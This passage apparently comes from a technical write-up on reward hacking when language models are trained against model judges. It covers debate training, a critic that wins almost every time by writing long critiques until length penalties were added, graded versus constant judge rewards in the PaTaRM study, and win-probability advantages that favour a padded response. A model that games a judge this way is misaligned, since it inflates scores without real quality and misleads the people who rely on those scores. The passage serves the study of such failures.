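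Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate. That alone could have delayed hacking, although it would not obviously explain the higher peak. The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the main experiments penalised critiques longer than 50 to 150 words.

### Graded rewards

A trainer can also make the reward depend on the margin of a win. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this while training a judge, not a policy. The judge scores a preferred and a rejected response several times each. It earns a reward whenever it scores the preferred response above the rejected response's average, or the rejected response below the preferred response's average.

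One version of the reward gave a constant 1.3 for any correct margin. The other gave 1.2 for margins of up to two points and 1.4 for larger ones. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed under the constant reward but not under the graded one. Jian and colleagues argue that giving the full reward for even the smallest correct margin encouraged shortcuts and made the judge's distinctions fragile.

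The nearest equivalent in policy training is to use win probabilities instead of counting only wins and losses. In the four-response example, this correctly keeps the advantages of A, B and C close together, but raises that of the padded response from 1.34 to 1.73. Using win probabilities therefore helps when the judge's confidence reflects real differences in quality, and hurts when the judge is confidently wrong.
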